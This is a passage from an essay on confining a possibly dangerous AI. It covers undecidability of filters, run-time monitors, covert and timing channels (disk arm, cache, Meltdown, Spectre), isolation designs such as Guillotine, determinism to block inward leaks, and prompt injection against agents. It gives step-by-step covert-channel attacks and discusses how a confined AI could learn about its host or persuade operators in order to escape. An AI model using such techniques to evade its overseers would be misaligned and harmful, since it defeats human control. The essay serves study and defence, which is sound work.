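Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted this way. This may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove.

The other option is to err on the safe side. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. No algorithm can decide which programs eventually stop, but an inspector can accept only those that stop within 100 steps. This inspector rejects many programs that would stop later, but never accepts one that runs forever. Even a better test must reject some compliant programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves a violation must omit some compliant program of about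 the rulebook's own length.

Unlike the preprint, the 2021 version of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" refers to "total containment" and allows for approximate solutions, adding that people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. That is true of the overall error rate, but if every error wrongly refuses a harmless program, the rate at which harmful programs get through can be zero.

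### Letting some outputs through

A defender of the impossibility argument can accept all this and still object that nobody would build a superintelligence to keep it in total isolation. Its operators would want answers from it, so a person or a program would have to choose which answers to release, and that choice again requires judging consequences in advance.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the objection precisely for filters on language models. They consider a model that can produce every finite string of text and a policy that forbids some of those strings. An exact filter blocks the forbidden strings and no others. They prove that such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

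If a model can produce every string, an exact filter for its outputs exists if and only if an algorithm can decide the policy. An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, an exact filter can be used to decide whether the policy forbids any given string. An algorithm searches through the model's prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that produces the string, which must exist because the model can produce every string. Applying the filter to that output then shows whether the policy forbids it.

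If the policy is undecidable, every filter must misclassify infinitely many strings, because a list of corrections could fix finitely many mistakes and make the filter exact. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues show that idealised policies about truth, or about what a text does when run as a program, are undecidable. They warn that blocking outputs can itself reduce safety, since a blocked output might be the warning or remedy that people needed.

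This is the best argument that undecidability matters more for AI than for Lampson's tax program, because the AI's operators need to filter the answers it gives them, the one path that Lampson left open. Undecidability rules out perfect filters, but it doesn't determine how often a good filter fails in practice. Amer and colleagues point out that their results set no positive lower bound on the average error.

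The theorem also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many of them and a table could in principle list whether each one is permitted. For a single yes-or-no answer, the table has two entries. The operators might still not know whether hearing "yes" would lead to disaster, so the harder problem is probably knowing what to put in the table, which computability theory can't help with.

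### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A host can also run the program under a monitor that steps in when the program is about to do something forbidden. Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which policies such a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps of the current run and can stop the program.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs to remember one fact, whether the program has read a file yet. If it has, and it then tries to send something, the monitor stops it. No algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will break this rule, but the monitor doesn't need to know, because it can wait for the attempt. It could deal with HaltHarm in the same way, by letting T run and blocking the call to HarmHumans. (Someone still has to identify every way of sending a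 message, and Schneider warns that some of them may be buried deep in the system.)

Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run separately, so that a program complies if every one of its possible runs passes.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

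Computer scientists call these policies *safety properties*. A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because the wait continues after the program stops.

Noninterference fails the first condition because it compares what an observer sees in one run with what the observer would have seen in another. Suppose one program always prints 1, while a second prints a secret bit, which happens to be 1. Only the second program leaks, because it would have printed 0 if the secret had been 0. A monitor that watches only this run sees a 1 printed in either case, so it has no basis for stopping one program and not the other.

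Stopping runs can even create a leak. If a program prints a random bit unrelated to the secret, and a badly designed monitor stops it whenever the bit is about to differ from the secret, then any bit that is printed reveals the secret. Stopping runs can't cause a violation of a safety property, because a program that satisfies the property still satisfies it when some of its possible runs are removed.

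A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading a file". This rule works if files are the only source of secrets and messages are the only way out, but it also stops harmless programs, such as one that reads a public file and then sends a greeting.

Hamlen and colleagues describe a less wasteful method, which changes the program before it runs. In their example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. No monitor can enforce this policy exactly, but a rewriting tool can alter each program so that any request for the directory's contents returns a list without the secret file. The tool doesn't need to determine whether a program would have reacted to the file, because no altered program can react to it, and programs that would have ignored it behave as before.

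## How well the builder knows the host machine

Hamlen and colleagues' rewriting tool hides a secret file because someone knew that a directory listing could reveal it. Most of the remedies discussed so far depend on such knowledge, since the builders of a host can block, alter or pad only the paths they know about. One might think Lampson had an advantage because the computers of 1973 were simple enough for their builders to know thoroughly, whereas a superintelligent AI would run on machines that no single person understands.

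Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find all of a supervisor's leaks, and events soon supported his doubt. Even for storage channels, he said the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage the supervisor provides.

### A correct proof and a leaking kernel

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls an early surprise from an experimental kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, which was discussed at a meeting at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula security model, which gives each program and file a secrecy level and forbids a program to read anything above its own level or write anything below it.

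The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a program with access to secrets could still leak them through the disk quota. It sends a 1 by filling the remaining space and a 0 by leaving some free. A program at a lower level reads each bit by checking whether it can create a file.

Neither program reads or writes a forbidden file, so neither breaks the rules. The proof was correct, but the model left out the amount of free disk space, which the lower-level program could observe. Goguen and Meseguer's later definition catches this leak.

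The US Department of Defense later required a search for covert channels in its more secure systems. Gligor (1993) reviews the search methods in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, and the results are discouraging. Some tools trace how information flows through a formal specification and raise an alarm wherever they can't prove that a flow is legal. On SCOMP, a secure Honeywell computer, one such tool raised 68 alarms, of which only 14 pointed to covert channels. Another tool raised 117 alarms on a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

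Analysts can also search by hand with a *shared resource matrix*, a table showing which of the system's operations read each property of a shared resource and which modify it. They look for a property that one program can change and another program, not entitled to the first one's secrets, can read.

The system's manuals contain enough information to fill in such a table, but they are incomplete. For three variables in Secure Xenix, the hardened Unix system, Gligor compares a table based on the manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half the operations that use one of the variables and a third of those that use another. Analysing the source code by hand is more thorough, but it took two programmer-years for the whole of Secure Xenix. Gligor also reports that people had done little practical work of this kind on hardware.

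That was a serious omission, because programs can leak information through the way a device does its job. An example is the *disk-arm channel*, which Millen credits to a researcher named Schaefer. A disk drive moves a head across numbered tracks. To save time, it may serve requests in the order in which the head reaches the tracks, much as a lift stops at floors on its way. Karger, Mason and colleagues, in *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, a patent of the Digital Equipment Corporation, show how two programs can exploit this:

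1. The receiver asks for track 55 and waits until the head gets there.
2. The sender asks for track 53 to send a 0 or track 57 to send a 1, and the processor switches to the receiver at once.
3. The receiver asks for tracks 52 and 58.
4. If the head is moving down towards 53, it reaches 52 before it turns round, so the receiver hears about track 52 first and records a 0. If the head is moving up towards 57, the receiver hears about track 58 first and records a 1.

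The receiver needs only the order of two replies, not a clock. The patent's remedy includes buffering and reordering the replies before any program sees them. But someone has to think of the channel first, and an engineer listing every place the machine stores information could easily leave out the direction of the disk arm.

Gligor concludes that designers can remove some channels by changing the operating system's specification, but that others will exist under any specification as long as programs share processors, buses or memory. Suppose two processors reach memory over the same bus. The sender either uses memory heavily or leaves it alone, and the receiver can tell which by timing its own memory accesses. Giving each processor a private cache doesn't help, because both programs can deliberately use more memory than their caches hold.

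### Lipner's virtual time

Denying programs access to real time can block timing channels without anyone having to list them. Steven Lipner considered this idea in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note. As Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarises it, each program would see a *virtual time* that depends only on its own activities. After executing ten million instructions, a program might always read its clock as one second, even if other programs had kept the machine busy and the work had taken three. The program could then learn nothing from its clock about what the others did.

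The host would have to control much more than the clock. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin list Lipner's observations that any program can roughly estimate time, for instance by counting the instructions it executes, and can manipulate time by waiting. If two programs run side by side, one can count while it waits for the other.

Lipner also noted that users can tell time without relying on the system. Someone with a wristwatch can see that an answer took three seconds. To hide the delay, the host would have to release each answer at a time fixed in advance, late enough to allow for the slowest case.

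Lipner thought that designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. But he said that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, 2007, *Confinement*) and might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

Processor time is a simple example of the penalty. Suppose the host gives each of two programs half of every second. If the first needs only a tenth of a second, a normal host lets the second use the other four tenths, so the second can tell how busy the first is. To hide this, the host has to leave the processor idle for those four tenths, even if the second program has work waiting. In 1975 computers were expensive, and many users shared one so that its time would not be wasted.

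Some experts doubted that timing channels were serious enough to justify such a sacrifice. Around 1976, Van Vleck told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels in Multics, a time-sharing operating system, were too slow and noisy to matter. Van Vleck recalls on the website Multicians that Mullen came back a few days later with two programs running on a large Multics system at MIT. A phrase typed into one appeared in the other a few seconds later.

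The sender either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read. A fast read meant the page was already in main memory because the sender had just used it, and a slow read meant the machine had to fetch it from disk. Other people were using the system too, but their only visible effect was an occasional X in place of a letter. Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

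Later designers tried a less demanding form of Lipner's idea called *fuzzy time*, in which the host makes its clocks randomly inaccurate. Millen also describes a system that adds an adjustable delay to every operating system call, so the operator can make a leak as slow as they like. Both measures slow a leak without stopping it, and the delay also slows programs that aren't leaking anything.

### From page faults to processor caches

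Mullen's method also works inside a modern processor. A *cache* is a small memory, much faster than main memory, that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose the confined program P and an observer O take turns on one processor. They share no files or memory, but they use the same cache.

1. O reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. To send a 1, P reads a lot of its own data, which pushes O's data out of the cache. To send a 0, P reads almost nothing.
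3. O reads its data again and times the reads. If they are slow, P sent a 1, and if they are fast, P sent a 0.

This breaks noninterference if the definition counts the time O's reads take as something O sees. If it counts only the contents of O's memory, the property holds, because O reads the same values either way. A proof that leaves out time can therefore be correct for a machine that leaks through read times.

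Researchers later found such channels in parts of the processor that few people would have thought to list. Evtyushkin and Ponomarev (2016), in *Covert Channels through Random Number Generator*, built a fast and reliable one through the circuit that supplies random numbers, and it works even when the two programs run on different processor cores. *Understanding Contention-Based Channels* measured channels through memory buses, encryption hardware and the counters that record a processor's performance. Their capacities were orders of magnitude higher than people had thought possible.

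All these channels need a sender that already has the secret and deliberately sends it. Kocher showed in 1996 that timing can also expose a secret that a program is meant to protect, because the running time of some encryption code depends on the key. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two much more general attacks, Meltdown and Spectre.

Both use the processor's habit of working ahead. To save time, a processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and discards the results if it turns out that those instructions should not have run. In Meltdown, a program tries to read a byte of the operating system's memory, which it has no permission to do:

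1. An affected processor fetches the byte and lets the next instructions use it before it enforces the refusal.
2. One of those instructions uses the byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory, and reads that place.
3. The processor refuses the original read and discards all the results, but the data from the chosen place stays in the cache.
4. The program times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

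Spectre makes another program, the victim, do the forbidden read. The attacker trains the processor to predict that a safety check in the victim's code will pass, then supplies an input that fails it. The processor starts working on that input before the check finishes. It discards the results when the check fails, but the work again leaves a trace in the cache.

Meltdown undermined Lampson's starting assumption that access control works. According to the processor's official description, the forbidden read never took place, and everyone who wrote or verified an operating system relied on that description. Affected processors had been on sale for more than a decade.

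The designers largely understood their own machines. They had built in caches and speculative execution on purpose, and probably knew that discarded instructions could leave data in a cache. They seem to have thought this affected only speed, not results. But they misjudged what a program could do by combining features that were each well understood.

Better documentation would only partly solve the problem. According to a post on the seL4 mailing list, researchers found Spectre and Meltdown by investigating where real hardware differs from the model. Verifiers usually respond to such differences by adding the hidden state to the model, as the seL4 team once did for a missing register. The post adds that this isn't really feasible when the hardware is undocumented or misbehaves.

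### Dividing and flushing what programs share

Operating system researchers responded with *time protection*, which deals with shared hardware state directly instead of looking for each attack. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that an operating system should provide it alongside memory protection, and describes an seL4 implementation tested on Arm and x86 processors.

The host has two basic tools. It can *partition* a resource, for example by placing P's and O's data at addresses that use different parts of the cache. P can then never push out O's data, however much P reads. The host can also *flush* a resource, which means returning it to a standard state whenever the processor switches from one program to the other. O then always finds the cache empty, whatever P did.

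Both tools slow programs down, because each program either gets less cache or has to refill it after every switch. Flushing takes longer when the cache holds more changes to save, and O could measure the delay, so the host has to make every switch last as long as the slowest one.

Time protection needs a shorter list than Lampson's, because the builders have to know every piece of hardware state that programs share but don't have to imagine how anyone might exploit it. For instance, if the host had emptied or divided the random-number circuit, nobody would have needed to think of Evtyushkin and Ponomarev's channel.

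Flushing depends on hardware support, which is often inadequate. Researchers tried the available flushing instructions on several generations of x86 and Arm processors and found at least one significant channel still open on every processor they tested. Flushing also can't help when P and O run at the same time on different cores and compete for a bus. To close that channel, the hardware would have to reserve a fixed share of the bus for each.

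The seL4 confidentiality theorem assumes that its hardware model is correct and does not cover timing channels. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the theorem cannot cover them because the kernel's verification has "no concept of time".

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* proposes to extend the proofs with a contract between hardware and software, under which the maker of the processor would guarantee that the operating system can partition or reset any state that affects timing. The proof would then have to show only that the time an instruction takes doesn't depend on anything another program did, not how many nanoseconds it takes. Buckley (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, formalised time protection and the hardware mechanisms it needs, in a form that can connect with seL4's existing proofs about storage channels.

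A completed proof would still apply only to processors that satisfy the contract. Someone would have to show that a particular chip does, and before 2018 chip makers would probably have given assurances about forbidden reads in good faith.

### Not sharing the hardware

The alternative is to stop sharing processors between secrecy levels. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that a processor serving several levels was bound to be either impractical or insecure. They proposed that each processor handle only one level and that levels meet only at specially designed disk drives and network units.

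They also dismissed as "clearly fallacious" the excuse that a channel can be left open because, if it is too hard for the developer to eliminate, it must be too hard for an attacker to exploit. This is even less plausible if the attacker is a superintelligence. Their disk server was never built, which Millen attributes, with some irony, to sponsors who preferred to keep believing it couldn't be done.

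*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is the most detailed application of this approach to AI. It starts with the *hypervisor*, the program that runs and supervises virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the software it supervises share processor cores and leave traces in the same caches, so the software may be able to learn about the hypervisor.

Guillotine has *model cores*, which run only the AI's code, and *hypervisor cores*, which run only the supervising software. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and no wire gives a model core access to the hypervisor's memory. The shared-cache method can't work between the AI and its supervisor because they share no cache.

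A hypervisor core can halt a model core, read and change its memory, clear its hidden state or switch it off, while the model core has no such control over the hypervisor core. The hypervisor core can also lock the AI's memory so that the AI cannot add new executable code while running.

The AI reaches the outside world only through *ports*. To use the network, it writes a request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, then signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it is acceptable, and puts the result in the same area. The hardware limits how often these signals arrive, so the AI can't overwhelm the hypervisor with them. The hypervisor can log everything that passes through a port.

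This hypervisor can be simpler than usual because it doesn't need to share the model cores among several users or imitate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove it correct, as others did for seL4. If the hypervisor fails one of its own checks, it shuts the system down.

Guillotine's last line of defence is physical. Its six levels of isolation range from normal operation, through closing all the ports and disconnecting the power and network cables, to destroying the machine by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, so the AI would have to win over a majority. If the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

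The Guillotine paper presents a design without a prototype or measurements, so the design's effect on speed is unknown. *Governed MCP* (2026), a later paper on controlling AI agents, still describes Guillotine as a proposal. It also says that Guillotine runs on ordinary processors with virtualisation features, but the original paper calls for special hardware. Ordinary virtualisation doesn't give the supervisor cores and memory that its guests physically cannot reach.

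Even if someone built it, Guillotine would leave some paths open. The AI can time the hypervisor's responses to its requests, which may reveal something about what the hypervisor is doing. Graphics processors do most of the computing for a large AI model, but Mickens and colleagues work out the separation of cores and caches only for the main processor. They treat a graphics processor as a device behind a port, and two AI systems that shared one might signal to each other through it. The design also relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious requests and outputs. They sketch several options for this detector without specifying one, and it would have the filtering problem that Amer and colleagues describe.

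Some later work still uses shared hardware and relies on *confidential computing*, in which the processor shields a virtual machine's memory even from the operating system that hosts it. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this slows most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%, but that attacks that exploit timing or discarded instructions remain a known limitation.

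*Airlock* (2026) uses confidential computing to confine AI agents that may be malicious, and notes that the protection is "subject to hardware-specific threat models". The hardware can leave large gaps in that protection. According to *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a newly disclosed flaw called StackWarp in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors lets an attacker tamper with a program inside a machine shielded this way.

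### Whether a cleverer program changes the problem

Since Lampson posed the confinement problem, no one has been able to assume that the builder knows every flaw in the host machine. The "arbitrary program" in his definition might already contain an attack that its owner had worked out over years of studying the same type of machine. The core of the Meltdown attack, for example, is only a few instructions long, and in 2010, before the flaw was publicly known, a short script containing them could have read the operating system's memory on an affected processor.

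A superintelligent program can also discover such flaws itself, perhaps quickly and in large numbers. This difference in rate matters a great deal for hosts that depend on repair. At present, researchers find a flaw, the makers prepare a fix and administrators install it, which takes weeks or months. An AI that found a flaw and used it the same afternoon would leave no time for a repair. Defenders can use AI to search the host beforehand, and AI systems were already finding serious flaws in 2026. But defenders have to find every usable flaw, because the confined program needs only one.

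The best case for a difference in kind is that a superintelligence might use physical effects that no engineer's model includes, such as heat or radio waves from the wiring. Lampson's remark that the channels are "certainly not infinite" is least reassuring here, because any given description of a machine contains a finite number of channels but may leave others out. Still, the free disk space that Schiller pointed out was also missing from the model, and a human could notice it. A superintelligence would look for the same sort of omission and probably find more.

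A higher rate of discovery makes patches and lists of known leaks much less valuable, but separate processors and fixed time slots keep most of their value because they also block channels nobody has discovered yet. Lipner judged the cost of closing covert channels unreasonable for a machine that many users had to share, but it may be reasonable for a machine set aside to hold one dangerous program.

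## What the confined program can learn about the outside

Every leak on Lampson's list carries information out of the confined program. Lampson doesn't try to stop the tax program from learning the make of the computer or the time of day. The receiver in the file-lock protocol does send information in when it acknowledges each bit, but this matters to Lampson only because it helps the program leak the salaries.

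An AI that plans its own escape needs information from outside. It has to know something about the host to exploit a flaw in it, and something about people to persuade an operator. Chalmers was concerned about this in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, the simulated worlds he proposed would receive no external input. People could watch the AI systems inside, but the systems could not see how people reacted.

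### How much a little input reveals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case that a confined program needs very little input to learn about the outside. Most of Yudkowsky (2008), *That Alien Message*, is a short story in which humans stand for the AI and aliens for its keepers. Stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit a second, and after a month and a half the 4,194,304 bits form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. Earth's people have an average IQ of 140 and plenty of time, and their scientists work out the physics of the world in the pictures. Eventually people conclude that they live in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, then trick one into mixing some vials that produce tiny machines in the aliens' world. By the aliens' clocks, this takes three days from the first conversation.

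Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that the limit on what can be learned from data is high. On average, one more bit can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits can single out one possibility in about a million. His standard for learning from data is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simple ones and updates them all on the data. It would need infinite computing power, but it would extract far more from the same data than human science does. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He would still bet, though not at extreme odds, that a superintelligence will fall far short of the ideal.

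The general point is sound, but the apple is a poor example. titotal, a computational physicist, points out in a 2023 reply that such a video can't show that masses attract each other. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than a neighbouring apple's gravity pulls on it, and the downward acceleration would look the same aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that they are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

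Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity, whereas this reply addresses the stronger claim that the AI would think it likely. The stronger claim is the one that matters for confinement, though, because an AI that lists the right attack among a million others still has to find out which one will work.

The humans in the story also have a great deal of help. They start with a whole planet's science and experience, which an AI that had seen only an apple would lack. They learn most of what they need for the escape from long conversations with the aliens and from the aliens' internet, so by then their input is no longer small.

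*Alien message contest solution* (2022) describes a contest on the forum LessWrong in which readers had two weeks to work out what had produced an unexplained binary file. They did it in two days. The file contained numbers generated by a simple rule, and the organiser thought the puzzle a little too easy, partly because the file used a standard number format. The contest shows that people can quickly decode structured data that follows a convention they know, which is only weak support for Yudkowsky.

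Yudkowsky also mentions a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome: data convey nothing about a quantity with which they have no correlation. Bayes' rule shows why. Let *H*₁ be the hypothesis that humans run the computer, *H*₂ the hypothesis that intelligent octopuses do, and *D* everything the program has received:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

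If *D* is equally likely under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, however well the program reasons. A webcam video would not pass the test, because webcams record three colours to suit human eyes, which have three kinds of colour receptor.

### Closing the inward path

*Side-channels* (davidad, 2022) relies on the same limit to argue that engineers can stop a program from learning about the outside world, even though they can't reliably stop outsiders from learning about the program.

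A program inside a computer has access only to the values it computes, while an outsider can learn what the computer is doing from any physical effect, for example by listening with a microphone or measuring magnetic fields. If the computer correctly computes a deterministic function, the values depend only on the function and its inputs. With the same inputs, they would be the same in a desert or a submarine, so the program can't use them to tell where it is.

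Limiting what the confined program can learn about the outside is noninterference with the roles reversed. The program must be unable to learn what anyone outside has done, except through its inputs. Noninterference assumes that users learn things only through the outputs they receive. That assumption is risky for a person, who could use a microphone, but much safer for software, which has no other way to observe its surroundings.

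davidad sets these conditions:

- The program has no clock.
- It has no access to a network.
- It has no source of randomness. (A fixed list of random-looking numbers would be acceptable, because it is just another input.)
- It has no other feature whose results can vary between identical runs.
- The machine has error-correcting memory.
- The inputs would be just as likely if the AI's makers were octopus-like minds in a universe with different atoms.

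Games of Go that an AI plays against itself come close to meeting the last condition. A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier. Even under all these conditions, the program might learn that its operator has at least a certain amount of computing power.

Security researchers had already proposed enforced determinism for cloud computing, where customers' programs share machines and may spy on one another. Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010) explain in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* that exploiting a timing channel takes two clocks. One is anything whose speed depends on the secret, such as a read from a shared cache, and the other is a steady reference to compare it with. Their operating system, Determinator, removes the reference clock, much as Lipner's virtual time would, but on machines that run many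 programs in parallel. Each job becomes a "pure mathematical function" of its inputs.

Determinator keeps all timing information out of a job, but it does reveal how long the whole job took. The cloud provider can limit this leak by returning results only at fixed intervals, but can't remove it as completely as Determinator removes leaks into the job.

Determinator could not run existing operating systems. Wu and Ford later built a hypervisor that gives complete systems such as Linux a deterministic view of time, but slows them by an amount that depends on the workload (*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, 2015).

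### Rounding, parallel chips, timers and faults

One commenter on davidad's post calls the argument a bit circular because a program can learn about the outside only through nondeterminism, so preventing all nondeterminism obviously prevents such leaks. That is true, but determinism is still a useful target because engineers can test for it without listing possible leaks. They can run the same computation on two machines and compare the results at every stage. Any difference means something other than the inputs had an effect, although a match doesn't prove that nothing else ever could.

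Another objection is that deterministic code can reveal the processor it runs on. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, 65504 − 65504 + 1 comes to 1 when added from left to right. If the machine adds −65504 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to −65504 and the total is 0.

Different chips can give different results for the same calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe a multiplication of two short lists of numbers that gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Their tests recover a chip's order of addition and rounding rules precisely enough for an ordinary processor to reproduce its matrix multiplications exactly. A confined program that could run similar tests could probably identify its chip, which might help it guess where an attack would work.

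davidad replied that binary arithmetic is natural enough for aliens to use it too, and that engineers could filter out the oddities that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every small design choice adds a few bits of information, and seems to be right. But these bits are of limited use, because rounding rules belong to the function itself. They may tell the program what type of chip it is running on, but not who is in the building or what another program is doing.

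Engineers can also remove much of this information. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. In their speed tests on larger inputs, the method made each training step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer. They wanted to make training easier to debug and audit, but the same arithmetic would also keep a confined program from using rounding errors to identify the chip's manufacturer.

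Another commenter, v-redex, argued that practical AI needs massively parallel hardware, which probably makes determinism hopeless. Suppose eight processor cores each add up part of a list, and the machine combines their totals in the order they arrive. Because of rounding, the final sum can depend on that order, which may depend on what else the machine was doing. This is more serious than revealing the type of chip, because it gives the program information about what is happening outside while it runs.

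davidad's answer is to fix the order and make the faster cores wait, which he expected to cost almost nothing compared with the best existing practice. That was roughly right for the simplest requirement. Rhyner and colleagues list one training system that makes repeated runs identical for about 2% extra time, as long as the hardware and the division of work stay the same. Their own method costs more because it also makes different chips and different divisions of the work agree.

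v-redex also raised Spectre, in which the confined program is the one doing the spying. davidad replied that such attacks depend on a clock or some other nondeterministic feature. But programs can improvise clocks, as Lipner observed, for instance by having one thread, or strand of the program, count in a loop while another reads memory. Aviram and colleagues prevent this in Determinator by giving running processes no shared memory that they can write to. A process can wait for a particular one of its subprocesses, but never for whichever finishes first, since the order of finishing would itself be a crude clock.

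A stranger timer suggested in the comments uses RowHammer. The number of memory accesses needed to flip a bit depends on how quickly they are made, so a program might place an instruction between the accesses and estimate how long the instruction takes from the number needed. The commenter didn't say that this would work, only that it was hard to rule out every trick like it, which seems right. Taking away clocks doesn't help once the program can make the memory malfunction, because the computer is then no longer computing the function correctly.

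Memory also fails by accident, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit. davidad cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at one to three million device-hours, which gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults. A run a hundred times as long would have up to six expected faults, but the program could learn almost nothing about people or the building from random faults. Faults that a program causes on purpose are more worrying, because it can choose where to cause them and repeat the experiment.

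### The circuit that became a radio

Hardware that doesn't compute a fixed function can acquire sensors that nobody designed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm tried many arrangements on a real circuit board, kept those that scored best and varied them. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

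Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed stable long enough to satisfy the scoring rule. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. One evolved oscillator stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The algorithm contained no information about radio and did no planning, so a superintelligence with the same freedom could presumably do much more. But Bird and Layzell think a device can develop a new sensor only if it is physical, its components have no fixed roles, and those components respond to many kinds of influence. They argue that a simulation can't do this because its programmer has to decide beforehand what can affect what.

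This supports davidad's argument. A digital chip gives each component a fixed role and pushes every signal to 0 or 1, so a faint radio wave normally changes nothing. Analogue hardware running an AI would not have this protection.

Even digital chips lose their determinism when used in unintended ways. Bird and Layzell describe an earlier circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable digital chip. The circuit distinguished a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, probably by exploiting stray electrical effects that a conventional designer would have avoided. A host that relies on determinism should therefore not let the confined program rewire the hardware it runs on.

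### What a language model has already read

Language models violate the condition on inputs during training, before the sandbox can control what they learn. davidad admits that collections such as CommonCrawl, a huge archive of web pages, are not assembled with care about what they reveal. Such text includes material on psychology, fraud, processors and Spectre, and quite possibly Lampson's note.

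Developers could remove selected subjects from the training text, and davidad's claim is limited to AI systems built for specific tasks. Developers might be able to remove virology, but human psychology is in almost everything people write. Using only text written up to 1900 would exclude microchips but still include many accounts of people flattering, threatening and deceiving one another.

Determinism can still keep the program from learning facts that its training text doesn't contain, such as who is on duty or whether the administrators have installed the latest patch. Guillotine's separation of the AI from its supervisor would help hide what the supervisor is doing. An attacker often needs such details, and also needs to know whether the last attempt worked. But the operators give some of these details away whenever they use the system. A request to fix a bug in this morning's software,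 for example, may reveal the date, which programs the operators run and where those programs are weak.

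## Who receives a leaked message

However much an AI learns from its operators' requests, it can't leak a message unless something outside receives it. Lampson had no reason to discuss this, because in his problem the receiver is the owner, who supplied the program, knows how it encodes the data and is waiting for it.

A covert channel leaks nothing unless the program's owner is observing it. Suppose the tax program slows the machine down in a pattern that encodes a salary. If nobody is timing the machine, the pattern is lost as soon as it ends, and anyone who did notice the slowdown would also need to know the code. But a message stored in a file can still be read a week later, and if it is in plain English, the reader needs no code.

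People who confine an AI they built themselves have no outside supplier who could receive a leak, so the receiver has to be someone else. A sympathiser on the staff could be the receiver but would hardly need a covert channel, because Lampson lets the caller see everything the program produces. An operator who wants to help the AI can read its answer and pass it on. The other candidates are an outside attacker and other copies of the same AI, and by 2026 there were real cases of both.

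### Attackers who write to the agent

The roles in Lampson's problem stay almost the same when an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, works with someone's private data. The user is the customer, the agent is the service, and an attacker takes the owner's place. The attacker didn't write the agent, but language models tend to follow instructions in text they read. An attacker can therefore get the agent to send the data to a place the attacker has chosen by hiding instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

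Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a leak in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access only the folder the user selects. A network filter let it connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

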